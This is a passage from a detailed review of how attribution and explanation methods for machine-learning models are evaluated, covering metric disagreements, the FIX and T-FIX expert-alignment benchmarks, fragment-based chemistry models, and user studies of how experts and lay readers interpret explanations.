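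*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) presents a more direct test, using scans from 45,760 UK Biobank participants. The researchers left the scans unaltered and chose prediction tasks for which they knew where the relevant information was. In one task, the network predicted the volume of the hippocampus, corrected for the volumes of other brain structures because the sizes of brain regions tend to be correlated. The researchers confirmed that the network's predictions depended on the intended region. Another task used small areas of white matter damage, whose locations vary between people and were available for every scan. GradCAM and LRP failed these tests, while SmoothGrad did well.

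### Whether a ranking carries over to another task

The largest comparison of metrics shows how much the ranking of attribution methods can depend on the choice of metric. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) applied 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics to photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional shapes. It used three types of network and three datasets for each kind of data, for a total of 7,560 combinations. Klein, Lüth and colleagues ran the comparison because 18 earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions, for example about GradCAM.

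Klein and colleagues tested whether metrics for the same criterion agree with each other, by checking whether the ranks each method received from different metrics varied less than random ranks would. For image data, 44% of cases passed for the 11 faithfulness metrics, 40% for the six robustness metrics and 100% for the three complexity metrics. Integrated Gradients passed in only 33% of cases for faithfulness. A study that used one or two faithfulness metrics could therefore have reached a very different ranking with others, although failing the test doesn't prove that the metrics disagree completely.

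When raw scores are averaged, a metric with no upper limit can dominate the others. Suppose method A scores 0.9, 0.8 and 5 on three metrics where higher is better, and method B scores 0.3, 0.2 and 40. The averages are 2.2 for A and 13.5 for B, so B wins, although A did better on two of the three metrics. Klein and colleagues avoid this by ranking the methods on each metric and then averaging the ranks, which puts A ahead with an average rank of 1.33 against 1.67 for B. However, ranking discards the size of the gap between methods, so a trivial difference counts as much as a large one.

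The number of metrics for each criterion can also act as a hidden weight. *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026) covers 13 methods and 24 metrics, of which ten measure faithfulness, five robustness, three complexity and six plausibility. A plain average over all 24 would give faithfulness 42% of the weight and complexity 12.5%, though an oncologist might weight them differently.

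The method with the best overall results in Klein and colleagues' comparison was Expected Gradients, another name for GradientSHAP. The other frameworks favour different methods:

| Framework | Data | Did well | Did poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommer and colleagues, faithfulness on the MLP | Temperature maps | Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, basic LRP rule | Gradient, SmoothGrad |
| Reynolds and Pan, composite | Genetic variants | Gradient | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP without smoothing |
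| *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, known location | Brain scans | SmoothGrad | GradCAM, LRP |
| Klein and colleagues, 20 metrics | Photographs, scans and 3D shapes | GradientSHAP | Varies by criterion |

Some of these results differ without contradicting each other, because the frameworks use different tests and different versions of the methods. For example, Reynolds and Pan gave GradientSHAP the same single baseline as Integrated Gradients, which explains why the two methods' results are nearly identical. DeepLIFT's results are also nearly identical to theirs, so the genomic benchmark in effect compares two methods instead of four.

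The effect of smoothing also varies between studies. Reynolds and Pan found that it improved recall and precision for every method except the gradient, whose scores hardly changed. Klein and colleagues found that it made maps more concentrated but did not substantially improve faithfulness or robustness.

Even the similarity between two methods depends on the task. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients fell into separate clusters for forecasts of the Lorenz equations. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.96 between the same two methods' rankings in networks that relate brain scans to behaviour. The plain gradient correlated weakly or negatively with them, down to −0.35.

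Inconsistent vocabulary makes it harder to compare frameworks. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 362 publications that introduce or use metrics for explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups by function. They arranged these groups under seven goals: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Earlier reviews list anywhere from two to twelve goals. Bommer and colleagues use "robustness" to mean stability under input noise, but in the brain-imaging framework it means stability under retraining, which Reynolds and Pan call "consistency". A scientist looking for the most "robust" method could therefore choose one that was tested for a different property than the one they need.

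The name of a method is not precise enough either. Sarpong and Commey point out that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Under their reporting checklist, researchers publish the assumptions behind every heatmap or ranking, which also helps others judge whether a published ranking applies to a new task. In the genomic benchmark, using the most common genotype as the baseline may have greatly reduced the recall of Integrated Gradients, so a geneticist who plans to use a different baseline has little reason to expect the same ranking.

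A team that publishes a benchmark needs to report the settings of its tests in the same way. The North Atlantic rectangle, the cut-off at the top 1% and the value of $\tau$ all affect the results, and none of them is part of an attribution method. If the team reports them, other scientists can vary them and check whether the ranking changes.

### How few frameworks include readers

Most frameworks do not involve the people who use the explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues cover only metrics that need no human participants, because these are cheaper and more objective. However, they describe evaluation with people as the gold standard for testing whether an explanation helps anyone. They also warn that people cannot reliably tell whether a strange-looking heatmap is caused by a faulty explanation or a faulty model.

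Complexity is usually the criterion meant to reflect the reader's needs. Klein and colleagues define it as whether an explanation is concise and understandable, and Bommer and colleagues assume that a few prominent features make a map easier to interpret. But both teams measure only how concentrated the attribution scores are. In the example of the drug and its booster, the scores (5,0) are more concentrated than (4,1), so a complexity metric would rate (5,0) better, even though it could lead a patient to stop taking the booster.

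Human judgement is also rare in the studies that apply these methods. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review of explanations in medical imaging, found that only ten studies (8%) used any human-centred validation. In studies of lung nodules, maps from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, overlapped by 73% with the areas radiologists had marked, compared with 41% for standard Grad-CAM. This overlap does not measure whether the maps helped a radiologist to read a scan.

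*Evaluating Explainability* presents a framework for medical imaging that is one of the few to assess usefulness separately from plausibility and fidelity. Usefulness is how well an explanation helps somebody carry out a particular task, and it has two parts, clinical relevance and interpretability. The distinction matters because an explanation can match the anatomy and still leave out what the clinician needs. For instance, a map that correctly outlines the breast gives a radiologist little help in judging how dense the tissue is.

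## Interpretability as agreement with experts' concepts

A scientist can learn very little even from an attribution that scores every input correctly, because scientists seldom think in the units a model takes as inputs. A cosmologist looking at a map of the matter in the universe sees voids (large regions with little matter) and clusters (small, dense ones), while a network receives the same map as 4,356 separate pixels. A cardiologist reads the shape of a wave rather than the voltage at one instant. Chemists think in terms of rings and functional groups (small sets of atoms that behave in characteristic ways). As Lopes Almeida and Pöhner (2026) point out in *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction*, a chemist can do little with a heatmap that ranks carbon 14 above carbon 12.

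A person therefore has to interpret the scores. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for molecular design in pharmaceutical research*, Lamens and Bajorath (2026) distinguish an explanation, which a computer calculates, from an interpretation, which restates the explanation in terms people understand and, in their view, requires human intelligence. Interpretation can lose information. For example, chemists often colour a molecule's atoms by SHAP score, but the model may also have responded to the absence of a fragment, and the drawing can't show that score because the missing fragment has no atoms to colour.

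Expert alignment measures how far the features in an explanation agree with the concepts that experts in the field use. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that helps to distinguish it from plausibility and faithfulness. Two models correctly predict that a patient is at high risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The first explanation cites the patient's age, 37, and visible distress. The second cites a temperature of 102 °F, a fast heartbeat and a positive result on SIRS, a checklist of signs of inflammation. A relative might find the first explanation plausible, but its expert alignment is low because clinicians would not prioritize those features. The second has high alignment but could still be unfaithful, because the model might have relied on which ward the patient was in and produced a standard list of signs afterwards. A tester would have to change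 the inputs and run the model again to find out.

### The FIX benchmark

In *The FIX Benchmark* (Features Interpretable to eXperts), Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2025) worked with specialists in cosmology, psychology and medicine on six tasks. They scored expert alignment by measuring how well groups of inputs match the features that those specialists reason with.

Suppose an input $x$ has $d$ low-level features, such as pixels, words or time points. Some method proposes a set of groups, and $m_i$ of them contain feature $i$. A function called ExpertAlign rates each group from 0 to 1. Averaging the ratings of the groups that contain feature $i$ gives $a_i$, and the FIXScore is the average of $a_i$ over all the features:

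$$a_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{g \text{ contains } i}\text{ExpertAlign}(g, x), \qquad \text{FIXScore} = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \cdots + a_d}{d}$$

A feature that belongs to no group counts as zero. For the two medical tasks, Jin and colleagues had outlines of the relevant anatomy, so they rated each group by its best overlap with an outlined structure $g^\star$. The overlap is the number of features the two share, divided by the number that belong to at least one of them:

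$$\text{ExpertAlign}(g, x) = \max_{g^\star}\frac{|g \cap g^\star|}{|g \cup g^\star|}$$

Take a surgical picture with only four pixels, where pixels 1 and 2 show the gallbladder and pixels 3 and 4 show the liver.

| Proposed groups | Ratings of pixels 1 to 4 | FIXScore |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| {1,2} and {2,3,4} | 1, 5/6, 2/3, 2/3 | 0.79 |
| {1,2} only | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
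| {1,2,3,4} | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 0.5 |
| {1}, {2}, {3} and {4} | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 0.5 |

In the second row, the group {2,3,4} shares two pixels with the liver out of three in total, so its rating is 2/3. Pixel 2 is also in {1,2}, which has a rating of 1, so the pixel's average is 5/6. The last three rows have the same score, although a surgeon would much prefer a perfect outline of the gallbladder to one group that contains the whole picture.

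Near-duplicate groups can inflate an imperfect FIXScore. If the second row lists {1,2} twice, the average for pixel 2 rises to 8/9 and the FIXScore from 0.79 to 0.81. Jin and colleagues note that repeating a group cannot raise a perfect score, but in describing the benchmark on the DebugML blog, the team incorrectly claims that near-duplicates cannot inflate the score at all.

For each of the other four tasks, experts helped write a scoring formula instead of outlining anything. The table shows what scores highly under each formula and how common ways of grouping inputs scored.

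| Task | Groups with high alignment | Everything in one group | Random groups | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe zones in gallbladder surgery | Match an organ that surgeons outlined | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Disease in chest X-rays | Match one of 14 anatomical structures | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Properties of the universe from maps of matter | Are nearly all void or nearly all cluster | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
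| Type of object from changes in brightness, such as a supernova | Follow a straight line with few gaps in the data | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Politeness in four languages | Contain words close in meaning to one category of politeness marker | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Emotion in Reddit comments | Contain words close to emotions and to each other on a psychological map of feelings | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

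Scores for different tasks are not comparable, because each task has its own formula, but comparing methods with trivial groupings within a task is informative. For the surgical pictures, putting everything in one group scored higher than every real method. As the four-pixel example shows, a single group that covers the whole picture scores the share of the picture that the largest organ fills, so its score of 0.46 means only that one organ typically fills almost half the picture.

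The maps of matter hardly separate the methods at all. The preprint of the paper, *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024), gives the formula as

$$\text{ExpertAlign} = \frac{2 - H}{2} \times \frac{\text{void pixels} + \text{cluster pixels}}{\text{all pixels in the group}}$$

where $H$ measures how mixed the void and cluster pixels are, from 0 if they are all of one kind to 1 for an even mix. If the groups do not overlap, this formula can never give a FIXScore above the share of the map that is void or cluster, however good the groups are. That ceiling probably explains why seven of the nine methods fall between 0.549 and 0.559, with random groups among them.

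The formula also penalises mixtures less than the surrounding text implies. An even mix should get zero for purity, but the printed formula gives it ½. For example, a group of ten pixels with six void, two cluster and two ordinary ones has $H = 0.81$, so its alignment is 0.48. Replacing $(2 - H)/2$ with $1 - H$ would match the text and reduce the alignment to 0.15.

The FIXScore depends only on the input and the groups of features, not on the model. It therefore rates the groups that an attribution could be expressed in, and a method can score well without describing any model. Quickshift, the best method for chest X-rays, only joins neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Jin and colleagues conclude that popular explanation methods align poorly with expert knowledge, but most of the methods they tested were ways of dividing an input into groups, and they did not test Integrated Gradients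 or SHAP.

### Language models' written explanations

T-FIX applies the same idea to explanations that language models write in ordinary sentences. It covers seven tasks: five from FIX (all except the chest X-rays), plus predicting cardiac arrest from heart recordings and sepsis from hospital records. Ten experts settled the criteria for a good explanation in each task. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 makes a patient more vulnerable.

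Havaldar and colleagues score an explanation in four stages, with another language model making the judgements:

1. Split the explanation into separate claims and merge repeats.
2. Give zero to any claim that the input does not support or that does not help to explain the prediction.
3. Collect the remaining claims that bear on each criterion $k$, and rate how well they meet it together: $A_k = 1$ for fully, ½ for partly and 0 for not at all.
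4. Give each claim its best rating and average over all $n$ claims.

If $K_i$ is the set of criteria that claim $i$ bears on, the score is

$$\text{T-FIXscore} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{k \in K_i} A_k$$

and a claim that bears on no criterion contributes zero. Suppose an explanation for sepsis makes four claims: the patient has a fever, the patient's heart is racing, age is a risk factor, and the patient looks distressed. Fever and a fast heartbeat together meet the SIRS criterion, so each gets 1. The claim about age gets ½ because it leaves out the threshold of 65. If the hospital record says nothing about distress, that claim gets 0. The score is 2.5/4, or about 0.63.

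The team rated the fever and the heartbeat together on the doctors' advice, because a single sign is not enough for SIRS. But the score does not penalize omissions, so an explanation containing only the fever and the heartbeat would score 1, whereas a FIXScore falls when the groups omit part of the input.

The team tested six language models available in January 2026. The table shows the models' range of scores with the simplest prompt on the four tasks measured by percentage accuracy.

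| Task | Expert alignment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Type of astronomical object | 0.63–0.89 | 4–24% |
| Emotion | 0.87–0.92 | 27–41% |
| Cardiac arrest | 0.32–0.68 | 39–68% |
| Sepsis | 0.36–0.56 | 59–65% |

Asking the models to reason step by step or to question themselves did not consistently improve alignment. Alignment was also not reliably related to accuracy. GPT-5.2 Pro's explanations of astronomical objects scored 0.85 for alignment, but the model got about three in four of the objects wrong. Havaldar and colleagues found mostly weak or insignificant correlations between alignment and accuracy within tasks and conclude that the two are largely independent. With 100 examples per task, they had an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 but only about an even chance of detecting 0.2, so a weak link may exist.

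The scoring seems reasonably sound but not precise. Machine learning students on the team checked 35 explanations and judged the stages 87% to 94% accurate, but they agreed with one another only moderately on the later stages. The astronomers also found cases where the scoring was too generous. For example, it gave full credit to the claim that fading at all wavelengths is evidence of a Type Ia supernova, although many other objects that flare up also fade that way.

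### Predictions built from chemical fragments

In chemistry, researchers have tried to build the experts' units into the model. Musiał, Zieliński and Danel (2025), in *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*, designed SEAL, a network that cuts a molecule into $K$ fragments and calculates a contribution $c_j$ for each. The prediction is their sum plus a constant:

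$$\hat y = b + \sum_{j=1}^{K} c_j$$

The contributions therefore account for the prediction exactly, without a separate attribution method. However, atoms in different fragments can still exchange messages inside the network. Training penalises those messages, but if the penalty is weak, a fragment's contribution can include information about its neighbours. For predicting solubility in water, Musiał and colleagues chose a penalty 20,000 times weaker than for one of their other tasks, to keep the predictions accurate. Even so, the average error was 0.47, compared with 0.41 for the best ordinary network.

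Fixed fragments can also be too coarse. In a benchmark with known answers, SEAL located indole rings better than six standard methods did, but was worse than most of them at locating boron atoms, which its cutting rules often leave inside a larger fragment.

Musiał and colleagues then asked people with at least a master's degree in chemistry to judge explanations for 19 molecules. Each question showed nine copies of a molecule, each with about half its atoms highlighted, and asked which copy best marked the atoms that make the molecule more soluble. Two of the copies were highlighted at random. SEAL's version got the most votes for 14 of the 19 molecules. This is good evidence that chemists find its explanations reasonable, but they considered only plausibility, as instructed, and had no way of knowing whether the network had used the highlighted atoms. SEAL's highlights also came from a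 different network than the one the other methods explained, so the chemists may have preferred what that network had learned about solubility as much as the way SEAL presents it.

Lopes Almeida and Pöhner change only the input. They cut each molecule into fragments with BRICS, a set of 16 rules based on the bonds that chemists know how to make, and turn each fragment into a single node with the sum of its atoms' features. Any graph network can then learn from the fragments, and any attribution method can score them directly. For molecules tested against BACE, an enzyme involved in Alzheimer's disease, this reduces the average graph from 34 nodes to 7. Networks trained on fragments predicted better than networks trained on atoms in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in the other five.

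An alternative is to keep the atom network and add up the atom scores within each fragment. Suppose fragment A has two atoms with scores of 3 and −2, and fragment B has one atom with a score of 1.5. Adding the scores ranks B first, by 1.5 to 1, but adding their absolute values ranks A first, by 5 to 1.5. Either total can also be divided by the number of atoms, which makes four methods. Lopes Almeida and Pöhner tried all four on BACE and counted how often the top fragment contained a motif that chemists already know to matter for binding. The rate ranged from 22% to 43%, compared with 28% for the fragment network and the 19% that picking fragments at random would give.

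The paper presents the fragment network's single answer as an advantage because it doesn't require choosing how to combine scores within a fragment. For Integrated Gradients, though, the plain sum is a well-justified choice because the fragment scores still add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the molecule and the baseline. With the plain sum, Integrated Gradients found a known motif in 40% of molecules, more than the fragment network did.

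The fragment network also depends on the choice of where to cut molecules. The motif that a chemist would name first for BACE occurs in 52% of the test molecules, and BRICS cuts through it every time, so no method could get credit for finding it. When Lopes Almeida and Pöhner ignored the fragments and compared atom scores with the intact motifs, the results for BACE were mostly close to chance. They don't claim that their encoding recovers known motifs better than atom scores do.

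### The conflict with discovery

The main objection to expert alignment is that it favours what experts already believe. The argument has four premises:

1. An alignment score rises when an explanation uses concepts that experts already accept.
2. An accurate model may rely on a pattern for which the field has no concept.
3. A faithful explanation of such a model has to describe that pattern, so its alignment is low.
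4. An unfaithful explanation can have high alignment if it describes familiar concepts instead.

If all four hold, a scientist who chooses explanations by how well they match experts' concepts will tend to reject discoveries and may accept false accounts of the model.

The four-pixel picture shows how this could happen. Suppose a network uses the edge where the gallbladder meets the liver, pixels 2 and 3, to judge where it is safe to cut. The faithful group {2,3} overlaps each organ by only 1/3 and leaves out the other two pixels, so its FIXScore is 0.17. An explanation that groups the pixels by organ scores 1, although the network does not use either organ as a whole.

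The first premise follows from how the scores work. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) support the second in *Explainable AI*, arguing that the best models may learn representations that are efficient for a machine but unintuitive to people. They also support the fourth, warning that explanations which mimic human reasoning can create a false sense of understanding. T-FIX is vulnerable to this problem because it checks each claim against the input but never against the model's computation. GPT-5.2 Pro's high score on astronomical objects shows that an explanation can satisfy experts' criteria when the answer is wrong. It does not prove that the model's explanations were unfaithful, since a model can apply the right criteria badly.

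The third premise is the weakest. Experts can often describe a new pattern with familiar concepts, just as "the edge between the gallbladder and the liver" refers to two familiar organs. Vinuesa and colleagues similarly argue that something complex can still be explained if people can build the explanation from simpler concepts. In the search for antibiotics against *Staphylococcus aureus*, the explanations consisted of molecular fragments, which any chemist can read, and they still led to a new structural class.

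The objection therefore applies more strongly to some scores than to others. A test that checks only whether an explanation uses fragments or organs still allows surprising results about them, provided the list of units is not too narrow. But when a test checks whether the top fragment is a known binding motif, as in the BACE experiment, a fragment that really drives binding counts as a failure if it is missing from the published list.

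Another reply is to test faithfulness first and use alignment only to choose among explanations that pass. This addresses the fourth premise and makes low alignment informative. If a faithful explanation includes something that experts do not recognise, the model may have found a new mechanism, or it may be exploiting a quirk of the data, such as the ward in the sepsis example. Researchers may be able to tell which by running an experiment, but not from the alignment score.

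SEAL offers a third option because its fragments are part of the calculation, not an explanation added afterward. However, the designer decides in advance which units can appear in the explanation. If an important motif spans two fragments, the explanation will divide it between them.

Alignment with experts' concepts is the right test when the science is settled and the reader has to check a prediction quickly. For example, a surgeon checking during an operation whether a suggested safe zone accounts for the gallbladder and the liver needs an explanation that includes those structures. Alignment is also a reasonable basis for choosing between two displays of the same faithful attribution, such as by atom or by fragment. But it is a poor way to choose an attribution method for finding new drug targets, because the laboratory may want unfamiliar candidates.

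### When experts disagree

Measuring interpretability by agreement with experts' concepts assumes that the experts share those concepts. Jin and colleagues chose mostly uncontroversial criteria and left conflicts between experts to future work. Havaldar and colleagues let users swap the criteria, so a score can reflect the priorities of the explanation's readers.

When experts' criteria conflict, the way a team combines them can decide the result. Suppose an explanation makes four claims, and expert A's criteria fully support claims 1, 2 and 3, while expert B's fully support only claim 4.

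| Criteria in use | Claims with credit | T-FIXscore |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A's | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 |
| Expert B's | 4 | 0.25 |
| Both lists together | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| Only criteria on both lists | none | 0 |

Each claim keeps its best rating, so adding criteria can never lower the score. Pooling the two experts' criteria makes this explanation look perfect, although neither would accept all of it. Averaging their separate scores gives 0.5, which describes neither expert's view. Reporting 0.75 and 0.25 separately, and saying whose criteria produced each, is more informative.

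The consensus among T-FIX's experts is weak evidence of agreement in their fields. Only ten experts covered the seven tasks, and they started from lists that a language model had drafted from the literature, leaving about 90% of the criteria unchanged. Experts who wrote their lists independently might have differed more, and comparing such lists would show how much an alignment score depends on which experts were chosen.

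How to handle a disagreement between experts depends on its cause. If two groups need different things, each should have its own criteria. The politeness task in FIX already does this, with separate lists of markers for English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. If the experts disagree about a fact, such as whether a protein causes a disease or merely accompanies it, separate scores show which explanation each side would accept, but only an experiment can show which side is right.

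## How readers of different expertise understand attributions

Interpreting an attribution takes knowledge of both the scientific domain and machine learning, so two experts who agree about the science can still draw different conclusions from the same attribution. Readers use domain knowledge to judge whether the highlighted features make sense, as when a radiologist recognises the part of a lung where pneumonia shows. To understand what the scores mean, for example that they depend on a baseline, readers need to know about machine learning. Most experiments with readers measure trust or how well people feel they understand, and few test whether people draw correct conclusions.

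### Butterflies and chest x-rays

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, designed an experiment in which the same people were experts on one task and lay readers on another. They gave 22 computer science students and 22 doctors three sets of pictures to classify. They taught only the students to tell male monarch butterflies from female ones, and taught both groups to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species. They taught neither group to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest x-rays, because they expected the doctors to know already.

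Each task had four pictures, each with an invented explanation of a model's classification. The explanation highlighted either the relevant part of the picture or an irrelevant part, and included a faithfulness score close to 0 or close to 1. The researchers had taught participants how to read this score. They told participants that every model was 97% accurate and asked whether they would recommend each model, on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

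The table shows how much average trust rose when one part of the explanation improved. Results in bold were statistically significant after a correction for the study's 36 tests.

| Readers and task | Relevant region, explanation faithful | Relevant region, explanation unfaithful | High faithfulness, region relevant | High faithfulness, region irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, x-rays | **1.81** | **1.11** | 0.82 | 0.11 |
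| Taught students, butterfly sex | **1.50** | **1.05** | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Untaught students, x-rays | 0.23 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Untaught doctors, butterfly sex | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | **0.80** |

The doctors followed the highlighted region on x-rays but not on pictures of butterflies, so the difference comes from what they knew about the pictures, not their profession. Once both groups had learned to tell monarchs from viceroys, both followed the region.

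Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on alignment with what they know, while lay people base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence about experts is strong, since every test of the highlighted region was significant. The evidence about lay people is much weaker, since only one of their four tests of faithfulness was significant, and on x-rays the students hardly reacted to the faithfulness score.

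Part of the experts' behaviour, which the researchers also call a cognitive bias, is good judgement. If a faithful explanation highlights the wrong part of an x-ray, the model is using the wrong part, and a doctor has good reason to reject it. If the explanation is unfaithful, the highlighted region reveals little about the model and should not affect the decision. The doctors' rise of 1.81 with faithful explanations is therefore sensible, while the rise of 1.11 with unfaithful ones is a mistake. They discounted the region when the explanation was unfaithful, but by less than half.

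Lay readers asked whether to recommend a model can also go wrong if they rely on the faithfulness score, because it measures the quality of the explanation rather than the model. A highly faithful explanation of a bad model is a reason to reject the model.

The groups may have been less distinct than the paper suggests. Han and colleagues write that they kept only lay participants who had misclassified all four pictures. Someone guessing between two diagnoses would get all four wrong once in 16 attempts, yet the published x-ray averages fit a group of all 22 students. The filter was probably looser than described, and some of the lay readers may have had a little relevant knowledge. Real attributions are also rarely as clearly right or wrong as those in the study, and they seldom come with a faithfulness score.

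### Familiar and unfamiliar digits

Domain knowledge also affects whether readers notice that a model is wrong. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested this with 96 native English speakers from the United States, Britain and Ireland. Each participant judged a network's classifications of handwritten digits, both in the familiar Arabic numerals and in the numerals of Kannada, a language of southern India. Next to each digit, participants saw the three training images that had most influenced the network's answer, so the explanations were examples rather than attributions.

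Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether each classification was correct and how helpful the examples were. Ford and Keane counted a correctness rating of 4 or 5 as accepting the classification and 1 or 2 as spotting an error.

| | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications that participants accepted | almost 100% | 90% |
| Errors that participants spotted | 77% | 43% |
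| Helpfulness of the examples when the network was wrong | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Time spent when the network was wrong | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

People missed more than half the errors with the unfamiliar digits, but they spent no longer on those digits than on familiar ones and found the examples about as helpful. Their trust in the system also did not differ significantly between the two scripts. A satisfaction survey may therefore not show that a reader cannot judge an explanation.

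The participants probably missed the errors because they did not know how much a Kannada digit can vary before it becomes a different digit. Similarly, the untaught students in Han and colleagues' study could not tell whether the highlighted part of a lung was relevant. But the digit study cannot show whether attributions would have helped more or less than examples. It also cannot show whether the examples helped at all, because everyone saw them. An earlier experiment by Kenny and colleagues, which used only Arabic numerals, included people who saw no examples. Those who saw examples judged the network's errors to be less wrong than those who did not.

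The percentages also slightly overstate how well the participants did. Ford and Keane's totals suggest that they left out neutral ratings, which were more common for Kannada. The network misclassified nine of the 21 digits in each script, although it was about 96% accurate in general, so participants had far more errors to find than they would in ordinary use.

Ford and Keane review earlier studies with conflicting results on whether domain knowledge raises or lowers trust. Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf found in 2021 that explanations increased trust among domain experts but not among others. Dikmen and Burns found in 2022 that people who received extra information about investing trusted a sometimes faulty assistant less and made fewer risky investments. In a 2020 study by Nourani, King and Ragan, experts trusted a system more if its first answers were correct, while novices overestimated its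 accuracy despite seeing many errors. These results are compatible if knowledge mainly helps people notice how good a system is and adjust their trust accordingly.

### Lay people and doctors reading SHAP plots

Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, trained a model to detect liver disease from blood tests and showed its real SHAP plots to only five lay people and two doctors. Each person rated three versions: the plots alone, the plots with a general text by a language model, and the plots with a text by a language model that had been given descriptions of the variables and the purpose of the liver disease model. They answered five questions about how well they felt they understood, on a scale from 1 to 5.

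| | Plots alone | With general text | With contextual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five lay people | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Two doctors | 3.25 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

The lay people found the plots alone almost useless, and even with the best text they rated their understanding only about as high as the doctors did with no text. The doctors said they preferred short explanations. The doctors' gain from contextual text, three extra points across ten ratings, is too small to interpret. The study did not vary faithfulness, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the results of Han and colleagues.

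It is also unclear what the lay people understood. The text explained that AST is a liver enzyme, that high levels may mean liver damage, and that the patient's AST score pushed the prediction strongly towards disease. This makes the plot easier to follow, but much of it explains the liver rather than the model. A model that used AST for a bad reason would get much the same reassuring text. In early trials, the language model also confused the baseline, which is the average prediction from which the scores start, with the prediction for the patient, and Dwiyanti and colleagues had to add definitions to its instructions.

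A much larger study, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, November 2026), found a smaller benefit from such texts. In it, 128 people rated seven kinds of explanation plot, with and without a text by a language model. With the text, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose by 0.26. The gain was largest for people with the least previous exposure to such explanations. Across both versions, people felt they understood a SHAP plot of a whole dataset least (3.32) and a text with highlighted words best (4.26).

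These ratings do not show that anyone read the plots more accurately, and some of the extra trust may have been unrelated to the plots. The researchers instructed the language model to mention relevant improvements in accuracy. For a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, it wrote that such heatmaps had helped inspectors find more defects. Participants could reasonably trust the system more after reading that, without understanding the heatmap any better. The measure of previous exposure is also doubtful. In this sample from a general online panel, 59% reported using explanation tools at least weekly, and many of them may have misunderstood the question.

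### Readers who know machine learning

Doctors and lay people differ mainly in what they know about the subject. Researchers have separately compared people who differ in their knowledge of AI. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reported hints from a case study that people with a technical computing background differed from others in how understandable they found an explanation and how confident it made them. It proposed showing the same explanation to two groups, such as engineers and passengers of self-driving cars.

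Ehsan and colleagues later compared people with and without an AI background in *The Who in XAI* (2024). According to Truss and colleagues, both groups found uses for explanations that the designers had not intended, and both placed unwarranted faith in numerical explanations. This faith matters for attributions because a score of 0.30 looks equally precise whether or not it would hold if the model were retrained.

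In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) compared ten machine learning novices with ten experts. The participants used DashAI, a program for building models without writing code, to generate and interpret three kinds of explanation: partial dependence plots, approximate Shapley values from KernelSHAP, and permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one variable's values worsens the model's performance.

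All 20 participants completed the permutation importance task, 18 completed the partial dependence task, and 16 completed the KernelSHAP task. Abarca and colleagues do not report how many of the four who failed with KernelSHAP were novices, which would have been the most useful result for comparing the groups. The novices rated the explanations more highly overall, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.082). The experts were more critical of missing details. Abarca and colleagues also conclude that the explanations increased people's confidence in the model, but nobody used the program without explanations for comparison.

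Other research confirms that technical readers make mistakes. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) cites two studies of data scientists. Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that data scientists widely misused interpretability tools, and Collaris and colleagues (2022) found that their expectations of feature importance scores did not consistently match the methods' assumptions. Together with *The Who in XAI*, these studies suggest that general training in machine learning is not enough without knowledge of the particular method.

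### Reading more into a score than it states

Xuan and colleagues studied what happens when readers want information that an explanation does not contain. They first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. All nine could tell from a SHAP plot which variables had affected the score most, and whether each had raised or lowered it. But four also thought the plot showed what would happen if the applicant changed a variable. One reasoned that because three variables had lowered the score, their values must be too low and the applicant should increase them.

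A made-up example shows why this does not follow. Suppose the number of credit accounts, $n$, adds $10 - 2|n - 3|$ points to an applicant's score, so three accounts are ideal, and the baseline is an applicant with three. An applicant with one account and an applicant with five both get 6 points instead of 10, so both have an attribution of −4. Yet the first would gain points by opening an account and the second by closing one. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem concerns the same inference, from a feature's attribution to the effect of changing that feature.

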